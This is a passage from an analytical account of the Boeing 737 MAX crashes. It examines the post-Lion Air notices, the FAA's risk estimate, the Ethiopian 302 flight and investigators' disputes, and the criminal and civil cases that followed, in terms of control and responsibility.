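A correct calibration in Florida, a proper test in Denpasar or a complete log entry would probably have saved Lion Air 610, but would not have protected another MAX from a bird strike on its vane. Only the design, the manuals and the training affected the whole fleet, and Boeing and the FAA could change them. After the crash they had to decide what to do about the more than 200 aircraft still in service.

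### Three notices in November

Boeing issued a bulletin for the operations manual on November 6, eight days after the crash. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, an order that US airlines must obey and that regulators elsewhere usually adopt. On November 10, Boeing sent a technical message to airlines that flew the 737.

| Notice | Contents | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
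| Boeing bulletin, November 6 | False angle-of-attack data could move the stabilizer nose-down for up to 10 seconds at a time. The trim switches could reverse the movement, but it could restart after 5 seconds. The cutout switches would stop it. | The name MCAS, its purpose, and the confusion that several simultaneous alerts could cause |
| FAA directive, November 7 | The same hazard and procedure, with a warning of "possible impact with terrain" and an order to revise the flight manual | MCAS and the Lion Air crash; any requirement for training |
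| Boeing message, November 10 | The name MCAS, the conditions that activated it, the speed and size of its movements, and its ability to repeat | The Lion Air crash, and a clear statement that MCAS used only one vane at a time |

In the first two notices, Boeing and the FAA also listed symptoms a crew might see, such as the stick shaker and disagreeing airspeeds, and noted that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the cutout switches. Boeing wrote in its list that the AOA Disagree alert would appear "if the AOA indicator option is installed." This was how Boeing first told most customers that an alert pictured in their manuals might not work.

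An FAA draft of the directive named MCAS, but a manager told the agency's engineers to remove the reference. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later explained that a name missing from the pilots' manuals might have confused crews in an emergency, when the agency wanted them to concentrate on recognizing a runaway stabilizer. Keeping emergency instructions short makes some sense, but the name was missing from the manuals only because the FAA had let Boeing remove it. A separate explanation for pilots to read on the ground would not have confused anyone in the air. Boeing sent one three days after the FAA issued the directive, following what it called "many requests" from airlines.

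According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, most MAX crews and airlines first learned of MCAS from Boeing's November 10 message. In it, Boeing wrote that the software used "input data from sensors and other airplane systems." A reader could easily have taken this to mean that MCAS compared several sources.

On November 27 Boeing officials met leaders of the American Airlines pilots' union. One official called MCAS "a little bit of software." Boeing officials also argued that a broken vane was not a single point of failure, because the trained pilot was part of the system and served as the backup. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane." Boeing expected to finish a software fix in "maybe six weeks-ish." Its representatives did not mention the test pilot's slow reaction in the 2012 simulator sessions,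 and may not have known about it.

### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

On December 3, FAA staff completed an estimate of the risk to the rest of the fleet, using the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. They expected 15.4 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change MCAS. These accidents would kill more than 2,900 people, or about 190 per crash, including five people on the ground for every 100 on board. A review board in the FAA's Seattle certification office considered the estimate on December 11.

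The estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the fleet's expected life as about 45 years, while the House committee gives 30. The two also disagree about whether the estimate allowed for the November directive. The committee states that it did. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the staff assumed 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and respond successfully within 10 seconds, which supports the committee's account.

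In simplified form, the calculation multiplies the exposure of the fleet by the chance of a dangerous failure and the chance that the crew does not recover:

expected crashes = aircraft × years × vane failures per aircraft per year × share of crews that fail

The published figures are enough to work out the rate of vane failures, if the crew is the only thing standing between a failure and a crash. With a 45-year life:

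15.4 = 4,800 × 45 × *f* × 0.01, so *f* ≈ 0.007

With a 30-year life, *f* is about 0.011. This means one dangerous vane failure for every 90 to 140 aircraft-years. The MAX fleet had grown from nothing to roughly 240 aircraft in the 17 months before the Lion Air crash, accumulating about 170 aircraft-years. The formula therefore gives between one and two failures, which fits the one known case, the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft.

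The FAA did not intend to leave MCAS unchanged for decades. It expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, about seven months after the estimate. The fleet numbered 387 aircraft in March, near the middle of that period. Using this as the average gives about 226 aircraft-years, and so between 1.6 and 2.4 vane failures before the fix. The FAA's own figures therefore implied that about two more crews would face a false activation while they waited. The chance of another crash depended almost entirely on how those crews would do:

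| Share of crews that fail to recover | Expected crashes in seven months | Chance of at least one crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.016 to 0.024 | About 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 15% to 21% |
| 1 in 4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 33% to 45% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 55% to 70% |

The first row is the strongest argument for letting the aircraft fly. The assumptions that produced the estimate of 15 crashes gave about a one in 50 chance of a crash over seven months. The figure of 15 makes the FAA's decision look reckless because it covers 30 or 45 years of doing nothing. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that similar estimates for other aircraft were 10 or fewer. That comparison shows little, because a lifetime total depends on how many aircraft a manufacturer sells.

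Even so, one chance in 50 was high by FAA standards. The Lion Air aircraft had flown 895 hours in about 75 days. At that rate, the whole fleet would log about a million hours in seven months. The certification limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would allow a 0.1 percent chance of a crash in that time, and the estimate was about 20 times higher. Regulators accept some extra risk while a manufacturer prepares a repair, since grounding aircraft for every defect would make air travel unworkable. But accepting it here was justified only if the figure of 99 crews in 100 was about right.

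The evidence for that figure was poor. Two crews had faced the failure. One crashed, and the other landed after several activations, with a third pilot in the cockpit. Neither used the cutout switches within 10 seconds. They had not seen the directive, so later crews should have done better, but nobody had measured by how much. The House committee also cites a 2016 University of North Dakota dissertation that concluded pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event. If the directive reduced the share of crews that crashed from one in two to one in ten, which would have been a large effect for a written notice, the chance of another crash before July was still at least 15 percent.

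### The reasons for not grounding the fleet

DeFazio asked Dickson in December 2019 whether the FAA should have grounded the MAX after the estimate. Dickson, who had not been at the agency when it made the decision, replied that the FAA had not known the root cause of the accident. But in later written answers he said that after the crash the FAA knew a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to trim the nose down, and that by the time it issued the directive it had decided the design had to change. Investigators took another year to explain the sensor, the maintenance and the crew's actions, but the agency did not need those details to see that one bad vane could endanger any MAX. Real doubt about the cause would also have been a reason for more caution.

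Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, gave a different reason. He told the committee's staff that pilots are part of the system and that the agency relies on them "to do certain things." When asked, he said the single sensor, the redesign and the missing alert had not raised red flags for him. Relying on pilots is reasonable for many failures, and no airliner could fly without it, but applying that principle to MCAS repeated the assumption that had just failed on Lion Air 610.

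In February 2019 Bahrami and other FAA officials described the accident to DeFazio and a colleague as a "one-off." The agency's own staff had estimated otherwise two months earlier. Bahrami told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of that analysis, and the FAA refused to tell DeFazio which of its leaders had known of it. The FAA staff in Seattle who calculated the risk may therefore never have shown the number to the officials in Washington with the most power to act on it.

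The FAA also defended its speed, stressing in Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* that it had issued the directive within about a week. The directive was quick and gave crews information they had lacked. But it came before the risk estimate, and the FAA added no further protection for crews once it had that estimate.

The FAA and Boeing had options short of grounding the fleet. The FAA could have required every MAX pilot to practice a false MCAS activation in a simulator, although the shortage of simulators would have made this slow. It could also have required a working AOA Disagree alert before further flights. Boeing could have stopped deliveries to limit the number of aircraft at risk. Instead, it delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes, so well over a third of the fleet in March 2019 had entered service after Lion Air 610.

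Boeing's statements in these months suggest that it did not regard MCAS as a serious hazard. On December 17 it told the FAA that it had identified false data from one vane during development but had relied on "engineering judgment" instead of formally analyzing it. It said this broke no rule. On January 30 it proposed the lowest level of training for the revised MCAS, in which pilots would only read about it. It wrote that the MCAS-related differences between the NG and the MAX did not affect flight safety or pilots' knowledge or skills. The FAA replied on March 1 that it doubted this level was enough but would evaluate the proposal in simulators on March 13.

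The FAA's Seattle office began its own review of MCAS in January, which gave the agency its first full picture of how the function worked. A draft dated February 8 found no violation by Boeing but noted that some of the evidence for compliance was in emails and internal documents and could not be traced through the certification plans. Management was still reviewing the draft when Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on March 10.

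The day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA told regulators abroad that it had no data to justify drawing conclusions or taking action. Many of them grounded the MAX anyway because a new aircraft had crashed twice in similar ways in under five months, but the FAA wanted evidence that the accidents were connected. On March 12 it completed a second risk analysis, based on the most likely explanation of the Ethiopian crash, and its staff worked overnight on satellite data from the flight. It grounded the aircraft on March 13, the day it had planned to test Boeing's training proposal.

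## Ethiopian Airlines 302: a second crash after instructions had been sent

The November notices gave crews information that the Lion Air pilots had lacked, and Ethiopian Airlines passed it on to its pilots. On March 10, 2019, the crew of flight 302 used the stabilizer trim cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first pushed the nose down, and the aircraft still crashed about three minutes later. The flight is therefore a better test than Lion Air 610 of the claim that pilots had control because they could turn MCAS off.

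### The flight

The captain, aged 29, had flown 8,122 hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer, aged 25, had flown 361 hours and had qualified on the 737 three months earlier. The times below are local and come mainly from the final report, the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). On the trim scale, 4 is neutral, lower numbers mean more nose-down trim, and one unit equals one degree of stabilizer movement.

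| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:38:34 | The aircraft lifts off. |
| 8:38:44 | The left vane's reading jumps and soon reaches 74.5 degrees, while the right vane reads about 15. The captain's stick shaker starts and continues almost to the end. |
| 8:38:56 to 8:39:02 | The captain tries twice to engage the autopilot, without success. He asks, "What's going on?" |
| 8:39:23 | The autopilot engages on the third attempt, about 1,000 feet above the ground. |
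| 8:39:45 | The captain orders the flaps up. |
| 8:39:56 | The autopilot disconnects with the aircraft descending at 1,400 feet per minute. |
| 8:40:00 | MCAS activates for 9 seconds and moves the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain then trims up for 2 seconds, to 2.3. |
| 8:40:22 | MCAS activates again and moves the stabilizer to 0.4. The captain trims up for 9 seconds, back to 2.3. |
| 8:40:35 | The first officer suggests the cutout switches. The captain agrees, and the first officer apparently moves them about three seconds later. |
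| 8:40:43 | MCAS triggers a third time, but the trim motor has no power and the stabilizer stays where it is. |
| 8:41:21 | The overspeed warning starts as the aircraft passes 340 knots. |
| 8:41:51 | The first officer tries for about five seconds to turn the trim wheel by hand. He says that it is not working. |
| 8:42:10 | The captain decides to return to the airport. |
| 8:43:11 | With the switches back on, the crew tries the autopilot again and makes two very short nose-up trim inputs. |
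| 8:43:21 | MCAS triggers a fourth time and moves the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1.0. |
| 8:43:44 | The recordings end. The aircraft is flying at about 500 knots with its nose more than 40 degrees below the horizon. |

Before the false reading triggered MCAS, it affected the autopilot. The aircraft's computers used the reading to calculate the lowest safe speed, and the result was higher than the speed on the captain's display. The autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed, and disconnected after 32 seconds because the aircraft was descending when it should have been climbing.

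The same reading kept the engines at takeoff power. The autothrottle, which sets power automatically, should have reduced it at a certain height. But the left altitude reading was falsely low, and the left and right airspeed readings soon differed by more than 25 knots, so the autothrottle never received a valid command to reduce power. The only sign of this was a label on the pilots' displays that still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1," and the crew did not move the throttles.

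The cutout switches stopped MCAS. In the two and a half minutes they were off, the aircraft climbed from 1,500 to 6,200 feet above the airfield. But the stabilizer was still at 2.3 units, and the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did.

### Why the trim wheel would not turn

The hand wheel drives a long screw that tilts the stabilizer. The load on the screw grows with the pressure of the oncoming air, which rises with the square of the speed and is nearly twice as high at 340 knots as at 250. Pulling back on the column adds to the load because the raised elevators push the back of the tail down and its front edge up, while trimming nose-up requires moving the front edge down. When the stabilizer is further from the right setting, the pilots have to pull harder, which makes the wheel harder to turn.

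The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report* (2020) describes tests of the wheel on a Boeing rig in Seattle. The rig could not reproduce a stabilizer as far out of trim as the one on flight 302, so the last row is Boeing's calculation.

| Condition | Speed | Out of trim by | Force needed on the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, on the ground | 0 knots | – | 9 pounds |
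| Test, in trim | 250 knots | 0 | 15 pounds |
| Test, in trim | 340 knots | 0 | 21 pounds |
| Test, out of trim | 340 knots | 1.5 units | 30 to 40 pounds |
| Flight 302 | about 340 knots | about 2.5 units | 42 to 53 pounds |

At 340 knots, each unit out of trim added about 9 pounds to the force needed to turn the wheel ((35 − 21) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 9.3). At 2.5 units, that rate gives 21 + 2.5 × 9.3 ≈ 44 pounds, which agrees with Boeing's figure. In the 1.5-unit test, people could not turn the wheel with one hand. The first officer faced a greater force, and at 15 turns per unit he needed about 40 turns. The testers found the wheel harder to turn at 340 knots than in the airline's training simulator, so practice there would have led pilots to expect a lighter wheel.

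A slower aircraft needs more nose-up trim, which would have offset some of the benefit of slowing down. In simulator tests in Addis Ababa, the correct stabilizer setting for level flight was 5.3 units at 300 knots and 6.8 at 220. With the stabilizer at 2.5 units, slowing from 300 to 220 knots increased the error from 2.8 units to 4.3, and the turns of the trim wheel needed to correct it from 42 to about 65. Pilots could not move the wheel at 300 or 250 knots, and could barely move it at 220. In another session, with the stabilizer at 2.3 units, a pilot tried to return for landing using only the elevators and engine power, but failed.

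The crew's best chance to recover came before they used the cutout switches. The captain's 9-second input moved the stabilizer 1.9 units, or about 0.2 units per second. At that rate, roughly 12 more seconds on the trim switches would have removed the remaining error, and MCAS could not have restarted until five seconds after he let go. Instead, the crew cut power to the electric trim with the stabilizer still far out of trim. The November notices mentioned that pilots could trim electrically first, but in the basic runaway-stabilizer procedure, pilots went straight from disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle to using the cutout switches, and then trimmed by hand.

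The notices also told crews to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight. The pilots turned them back on, but by then they had been unable to move the trim wheel by hand, and the electric motor was the only other way to trim. A long nose-up input might still have worked. The flight recorder data show two brief ones, and MCAS activated five seconds after the second. It is not clear from the recordings why the inputs were so short.

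### What the investigators disagreed about

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau named one probable cause, the repeated nose-down movements that MCAS made in response to false data. The contributing factors it listed also concern MCAS and Boeing. Amdeye Ayalew, who led the investigation, blamed Boeing for failing to disclose the problems with MCAS early, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022).

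The NTSB and France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, took part in the investigation. Both accepted the findings on MCAS but thought the report included too little about the crew and the airline. Under international rules, they could ask for their comments to appear with the report. When the NTSB (2022) published its own comments, it explained that the Ethiopian investigators had instead linked to older versions of the comments. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes the dispute as a rare split among agencies investigating an accident together.

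The investigating agencies disagreed first about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian report attributes the false reading to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. In December 2018, less than three weeks after delivery, pilots had reported fluctuating altitude readings and rolling under autopilot. Three days before the crash, the auxiliary power unit shut itself down. The NTSB (2023) concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. According to the BEA, the sensor's manufacturer had reached the same conclusion from wind-tunnel tests and analysis of how the part breaks, and investigators had presented the results in Addis Ababa in September 2019.

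A bird strike is a much better explanation than a production fault. Ethiopia's own interim report found that the vane's heater failed at the same moment as both sensors measuring the vane's angle began giving similar false values, which is consistent with a single event. A failed heater would hardly have mattered in air of about 16°C. The maintenance log also doesn't show the December faults returning. Boeing would be responsible for a production fault but not for a bird strike, so the cause affects how much of the blame it bears. But the cause does not change the case against MCAS, because an airliner has to survive the loss of one exposed vane.

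A second disagreement concerned the messages warning that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings differed. The flight recorder does not store these messages. The Ethiopian investigators concluded that the messages never appeared, although they had calculated in their interim report that the messages should have appeared within seven seconds of the vane's failure. The BEA and NTSB disagreed, citing that calculation and simulator tests. Since the pilots never mentioned the messages, the BEA thinks they probably did not see them.

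The BEA focused mainly on the 75 seconds before MCAS first activated. When the stick shaker started, the crew should have held the column, disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, and lowered the nose, but they only lowered the nose. The airspeed message called for another checklist, in which the pilots turn off the automatic systems and set the nose at 10 degrees and the engines at 80 percent. But the engines stayed at about 94 percent, and the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot. The BEA considered communication between the pilots poor and thought the first officer seemed overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started.

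These criticisms are well founded, and lower power would have given the crew more time. But following the checklists might not have stopped MCAS from activating. The Lion Air captain on October 28 had identified the false readings, and MCAS still activated. The Ethiopian captain's wish to use the autopilot was less unreasonable than the BEA suggests, because MCAS did not work while the autopilot was on, though nothing on the recording shows that this was his reason.

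The NTSB made a stronger claim than the BEA. In comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, it argued that managing the emergency properly under existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane." Its best evidence is the captain's two-second trim input after the first MCAS activation, which reversed about a tenth of the stabilizer movement. Crews in Boeing's engineering simulator told investigators that they instinctively trimmed as much as they needed to relieve the force on the control column, but those crews presumably knew what they were there to test.

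The Ethiopian report attributes the crew's actions to the stick shaker and the rapid onset of contradictory signals, which it says can cause "a total loss of understanding." It adds that Boeing's recommended stall training did not cover a stall warning during departure. These points are reasonable but call for the closer study of the crew's performance that the BEA and NTSB wanted. Both agencies also objected to the published cockpit transcript. The NTSB said the Ethiopian investigators had removed important statements by the crew and added commentary without the other agencies' agreement. The BEA said the missing passages showed the first officer's difficulties.

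None of the three agencies was a complete outsider. The Ethiopian bureau answers to the transport ministry of a government that owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that built and certified the aircraft. The BEA had less apparent reason to protect Boeing, since much of Airbus is based in France, and it largely agreed with the NTSB about the crew.

### Whether the crew was prepared

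After the crash, Ethiopian Airlines claimed that its pilots had acted in "full compliance with the emergency procedures," The Independent reported. The pilots had used the cutout switches, but they left the autothrottle engaged and later turned the switches back on.

The airline had sent the November instructions through Logipad, an electronic document system for pilots. The Ethiopian investigators concluded that the crew knew about them. The BEA objected that the airline had used only Logipad and so could not tell whether pilots had read and understood the instructions. The NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to ensure that its crews were ready to follow the instructions, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*.

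The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, which is some evidence that the instructions had reached the crew. He was the less experienced pilot, but he had passed a simulator check on December 3, almost a month after the notices. The captain's last simulator check was on October 1, four weeks before the Lion Air crash, and his next was not due until the end of March. The records do not include details of what either pilot practiced.

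The airline could have arranged a short simulator session, or at least tested its pilots on the notices. But the regulators, including Ethiopia's, had required airlines to pass on the instructions, not to provide training. Reading that the control column may become heavy does not prepare a pilot for the force needed to move it, or for a trim wheel that he cannot turn.

### Alerts that contradicted each other

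The crew also had to work out which instructions applied. By the time they used the cutout switches, they had faced the stick shaker, a caution light for the vane's heater, repeated autopilot warnings, a "don't sink" voice alert and probably the two disagree messages. Red and black stripes ran the whole length of the captain's speed scale. Later, the overspeed warning sounded while the stick shaker was still indicating that the aircraft was too slow to stay in the air.

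These warnings pointed to different checklists. The stick shaker suggested a stall, the disagree messages suggested bad airspeed data, and the moving trim wheel suggested a runaway stabilizer. The caution light was the most direct indication of the source, but the pilots did not read out "left alpha vane" until 8:42:54, more than four minutes after the vane failed.

Habits from the older 737 may also have misled the pilots. On the 737 NG, pulling back on the column cuts off any electric trim that is pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this protection on the MAX while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling. The captain's strong pull would have stopped the trim on the aircraft he had flown most, but it did not on the MAX.

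In discussing such failures in September 2019, the NTSB had cited research on emergencies showing that competing alerts can overwhelm pilots and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. In closely connected systems, one broken part sets off an alarm in every system that depends on it. The NTSB compared the two accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Blocked speed sensors on that Airbus produced a series of failure messages, and French investigators found that these had not helped the crew identify the problem.

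The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Three concerned existing aircraft. Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX, and other manufacturers their own airliners, wherever they had assumed an immediate and correct response from pilots. The assessments should include every alert that might accompany a failure. The FAA should also notify foreign regulators.
- Two called for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for rules requiring manufacturers to use them. A joint FAA and industry study had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design.
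- The other two called for standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first, and then for a requirement to install them.

According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that this work did not analyze the accident pilots' actions. The agency's later claim that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered is compatible with this work, because a recovery can be possible for a well-prepared crew and still be too difficult for a designer to count on.

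The crew of flight 302 therefore needed more than the instructions they had. One of the pilots thought of the right switches, but only after 38 seconds. Boeing had assumed four seconds, and the FAA had used ten in its risk estimate. By then the stabilizer was so far out of place that neither pilot could easily hold the column alone or turn the trim wheel by hand. They could still have saved the aircraft by trimming electrically until the column felt light, then switching off the electric trim and throttling back. They are not known to have practiced that sequence.

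### Blaming the pilots

*Safety board*, an Associated Press article by Koenig and Krisher, reported Boeing's argument that the pilots should have diagnosed the problem quickly and followed a long-standing procedure. William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, argued this more fully in the New York Times Magazine in September 2019. He saw the accidents largely as failures of airmanship, the basic flying skill and judgment that let a pilot handle an unfamiliar fault, and thought a competent crew should have handled a false MCAS activation as a runaway trim.

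The recorders on flight 302 partly support the argument about poor airmanship, because trimming away a heavy load and reducing power when the aircraft is too fast are basic skills that do not depend on knowing about MCAS. The argument is weaker as an explanation of both accidents. Three crews from two airlines faced the failure. All were licensed and had passed recent checks, but only the crew with a third pilot in the cockpit landed safely. If pilots were generally less skilled than Boeing had assumed, Boeing and the FAA needed to know that before they made the safety of MCAS depend on pilots' skill.

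Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives a reason for suspicion when blame settles on the operator. Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human may take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over the failure, and so protect the technology's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading.

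Elish's idea allows for operator error, and it fits flight 302 best when read that way. Boeing treated the pilots as the safeguard for MCAS, which it had designed to depend on one vane. The pilots had real power over MCAS, but it came late and took considerable strength to use. Holding them mainly responsible would assign them much more control than they had.

The official Ethiopian account has the opposite fault of barely examining the crew's mistakes. This spares the two dead pilots some blame, but it also lets the airline avoid questions about Logipad, the captain's five months without a simulator check, and his pairing with a first officer who had 361 hours. Ethiopian Airlines could have changed all three before March 10 without waiting for Boeing's software.

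## Who was held responsible, and whether anyone had control

US prosecutors brought criminal charges against one company and one person over the 737 MAX, and convicted neither. In civil court, Boeing has accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash, and juries have awarded about $107 million to three victims' families. These cases left much unsettled about who controlled MCAS, because the criminal charge against Boeing concerned what it told one group at the FAA, and in the civil trials of 2026 Boeing disputed only how much it should pay.

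### The criminal cases

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed the same day to defer prosecution for three years. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. The conspiracy began in November 2016, more than seven months after Boeing approved the redesign. The charge did not cover the single sensor, the safety assessment or the decision to keep the aircraft flying after Lion Air 610.

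The Department decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor, partly because senior management had not "facilitated" the misconduct. It also noted that other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the redesign. This counts in Boeing's favor, since a company determined to hide the change would be unlikely to have described it to colleagues of the people it was deceiving. Boeing went further in a statement quoted by Inside Defense, saying that the agreement was based on "the conduct of two former Boeing employees."

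Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion. About 70 percent was compensation for airlines, including money Boeing had already paid them, and 20 percent was for victims' families. The remaining $243.6 million was a penalty equal to Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. Sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of one to two times that amount, and the Justice Department chose the minimum. Such a fine is a weak deterrent. If a company gains *G* from a deception and has a probability *p* of paying a fine of the same size, its expected profit is *G* − *pG* = (1 − *p*)*G*, which is positive unless it is certain to pay. The compensation and the grounding cost Boeing far more, but only because of the crashes, and a similar deception that led to no accident would probably have cost it nothing.

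Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, was the only person charged. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, he faced two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud, for allegedly deceiving the FAA and scheming to obtain tens of millions of dollars from airlines. AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* reports that four of the six charges went to trial in March 2022. Stacey Klein, an FAA official, testified that Forkner had shouted and slammed his hands on the table in meetings about training. His lawyers argued that coworkers had kept the redesign from him and that he was a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours, or less than one according to Courthouse News.

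Jurors do not have to explain a verdict, so nobody can be sure whether they accepted the defense's account or only doubted that prosecutors had proved a scheme to defraud airlines. But the acquittal was awkward for the case against Boeing, because the company had admitted committing a crime through two employees and he was the only one of them to stand trial.

In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that relatives of the dead were victims of Boeing's crime under federal law, because the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them. This gave them a right to be consulted. In May 2024 the Justice Department announced that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate fraud-prevention program, which reopened the prosecution. Two more attempts to settle the case followed.

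| Agreement | Conviction | Money | Outside oversight | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution, January 2021 | None if Boeing complied | $2.51 billion, including the $243.6 million penalty | None, but Boeing had to report to the Department | The Department found a breach in May 2024 |
| Guilty plea, July 2024 | Yes | A $243.6 million fine and at least $455 million for compliance and safety | An independent monitor | The court rejected it in December 2024 |
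| Non-prosecution, May 2025 | None | $1.1 billion in fines, compensation, and safety and quality measures | A consultant of Boeing's choice | The court dismissed the charge in November 2025 |

JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024) gives the terms of the plea, and Fortune (2025) gives those of the last agreement. Many families opposed both the plea and the agreement. Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died on flight 302, led a group that asked the court to consider a longer account of the facts. In *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts*, Connolly Ryan (2024) called the version Boeing and the government had agreed on "limited."

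Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge reluctantly. The Department had cited the "uncertainty and litigation risk" of a trial, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. O'Connor agreed with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability," but FlightGlobal reported that he found he had no legal power to refuse a dismissal merely because he disagreed with it. Thirty-one families appealed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

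The families lost in the Fifth Circuit on March 31, 2026. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the judges held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, leaving nothing in it to challenge, and that prosecutors had adequately consulted the families about the 2025 deal. They also held that the law on victims' rights gave an appeals court no power to review the dismissal itself. The court refused a rehearing on May 22, and its decision took effect on June 18, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's official chronology of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

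One sentence in the March opinion attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. That explanation is natural in a fraud case about training, but it is too simple. The crew of flight 302 had received the November notices and still could not recover. Software that required both vanes to agree would have prevented both accidents even if no pilot had known about MCAS.

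### The civil trials

Boeing settled nearly all the families' lawsuits on confidential terms, including, in February 2026, the last one from the Lion Air crash. Three lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash reached a verdict. In the first, in November 2025, a victim's widower was awarded $28.45 million, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026). In May 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American. On August 12 another awarded $29 million to Connolly Ryan's family. Her lawyer said she had wanted accountability from a jury rather than money from Boeing directly, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). Two lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash remained open after that verdict.

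Boeing's lawyer, Dan Webb, told the court in the Stumo case that the two sides disagreed only about the amount. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reported that in the August trial, Connolly Ryan heard Boeing admit "100% responsibility" for the crash in a public courtroom for the first time. A company may make such an admission for practical reasons, such as avoiding weeks of testimony about its employees' conduct. A defendant can also accept full legal liability for an accident to which others contributed, so the admission does not rule out mistakes by others. Still, it is hard to reconcile with Boeing's earlier criticism of the pilots.

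### What MCAS responded to

Whether MCAS met the tracking condition depends on how it behaved when the facts or the pilots' wishes changed. Most of this is already clear from its design and the flight recorder data.

| Change | Effect on MCAS |
|---|---|
| The vane in use reads above the threshold | It moves the stabilizer nose-down |
| The other vane shows a normal angle | None |
| The aircraft is near the ground or already descending | None |
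| A pilot pulls back on the column | None |
| A pilot trims nose-up | It stops, but can start again five seconds after the pilot lets go |
| A pilot extends the flaps or engages the autopilot | It stops for as long as that lasts |

Boeing and the FAA both wanted MCAS to make the column heavy enough near a stall. When the vane failed, MCAS moved the stabilizer in the same way on an aircraft that was nowhere near a stall. Neither Boeing nor the FAA wanted this, and the pilots wanted to climb. The accidents were therefore not a conflict in which the designers' wishes prevailed over the pilots'.

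MCAS responded to some of the pilots' actions, but its responses poorly matched what they intended. The Lion Air captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times. A human copilot would have understood after two or three corrections that he wanted the nose to stay up, but MCAS reset after each one and pushed the nose down again. MCAS also stopped when he lowered the flaps, but he did not know that the flaps affected it, so he could not use them to control it.

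A defender of the design could argue that the relevant system is the whole aircraft with its crew, not just one piece of software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory allows this reading, and it is the right one for an airliner, because designers have always counted on pilots to correct some failures. On October 28 that larger system did respond to the right reasons, since the crew cut the power to the trim motor and landed. But tracking has to hold across the circumstances in which people will rely on the system, and only one of the three crews restored control.

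### Who understood MCAS and accepted responsibility for it

Before the first crash, the people at Boeing who might have satisfied the tracing condition each fell short in a different way.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved the redesign without knowing its two main faults. The authorized representative who raised both in 2016 understood much more than Teal, but could reasonably have thought the matter settled. The engineers who met that June discussed the relevant failure but misjudged its effects. Forkner knew that MCAS could operate at low speed, but there is no sign that he knew what a faulty angle-of-attack vane could make it do.

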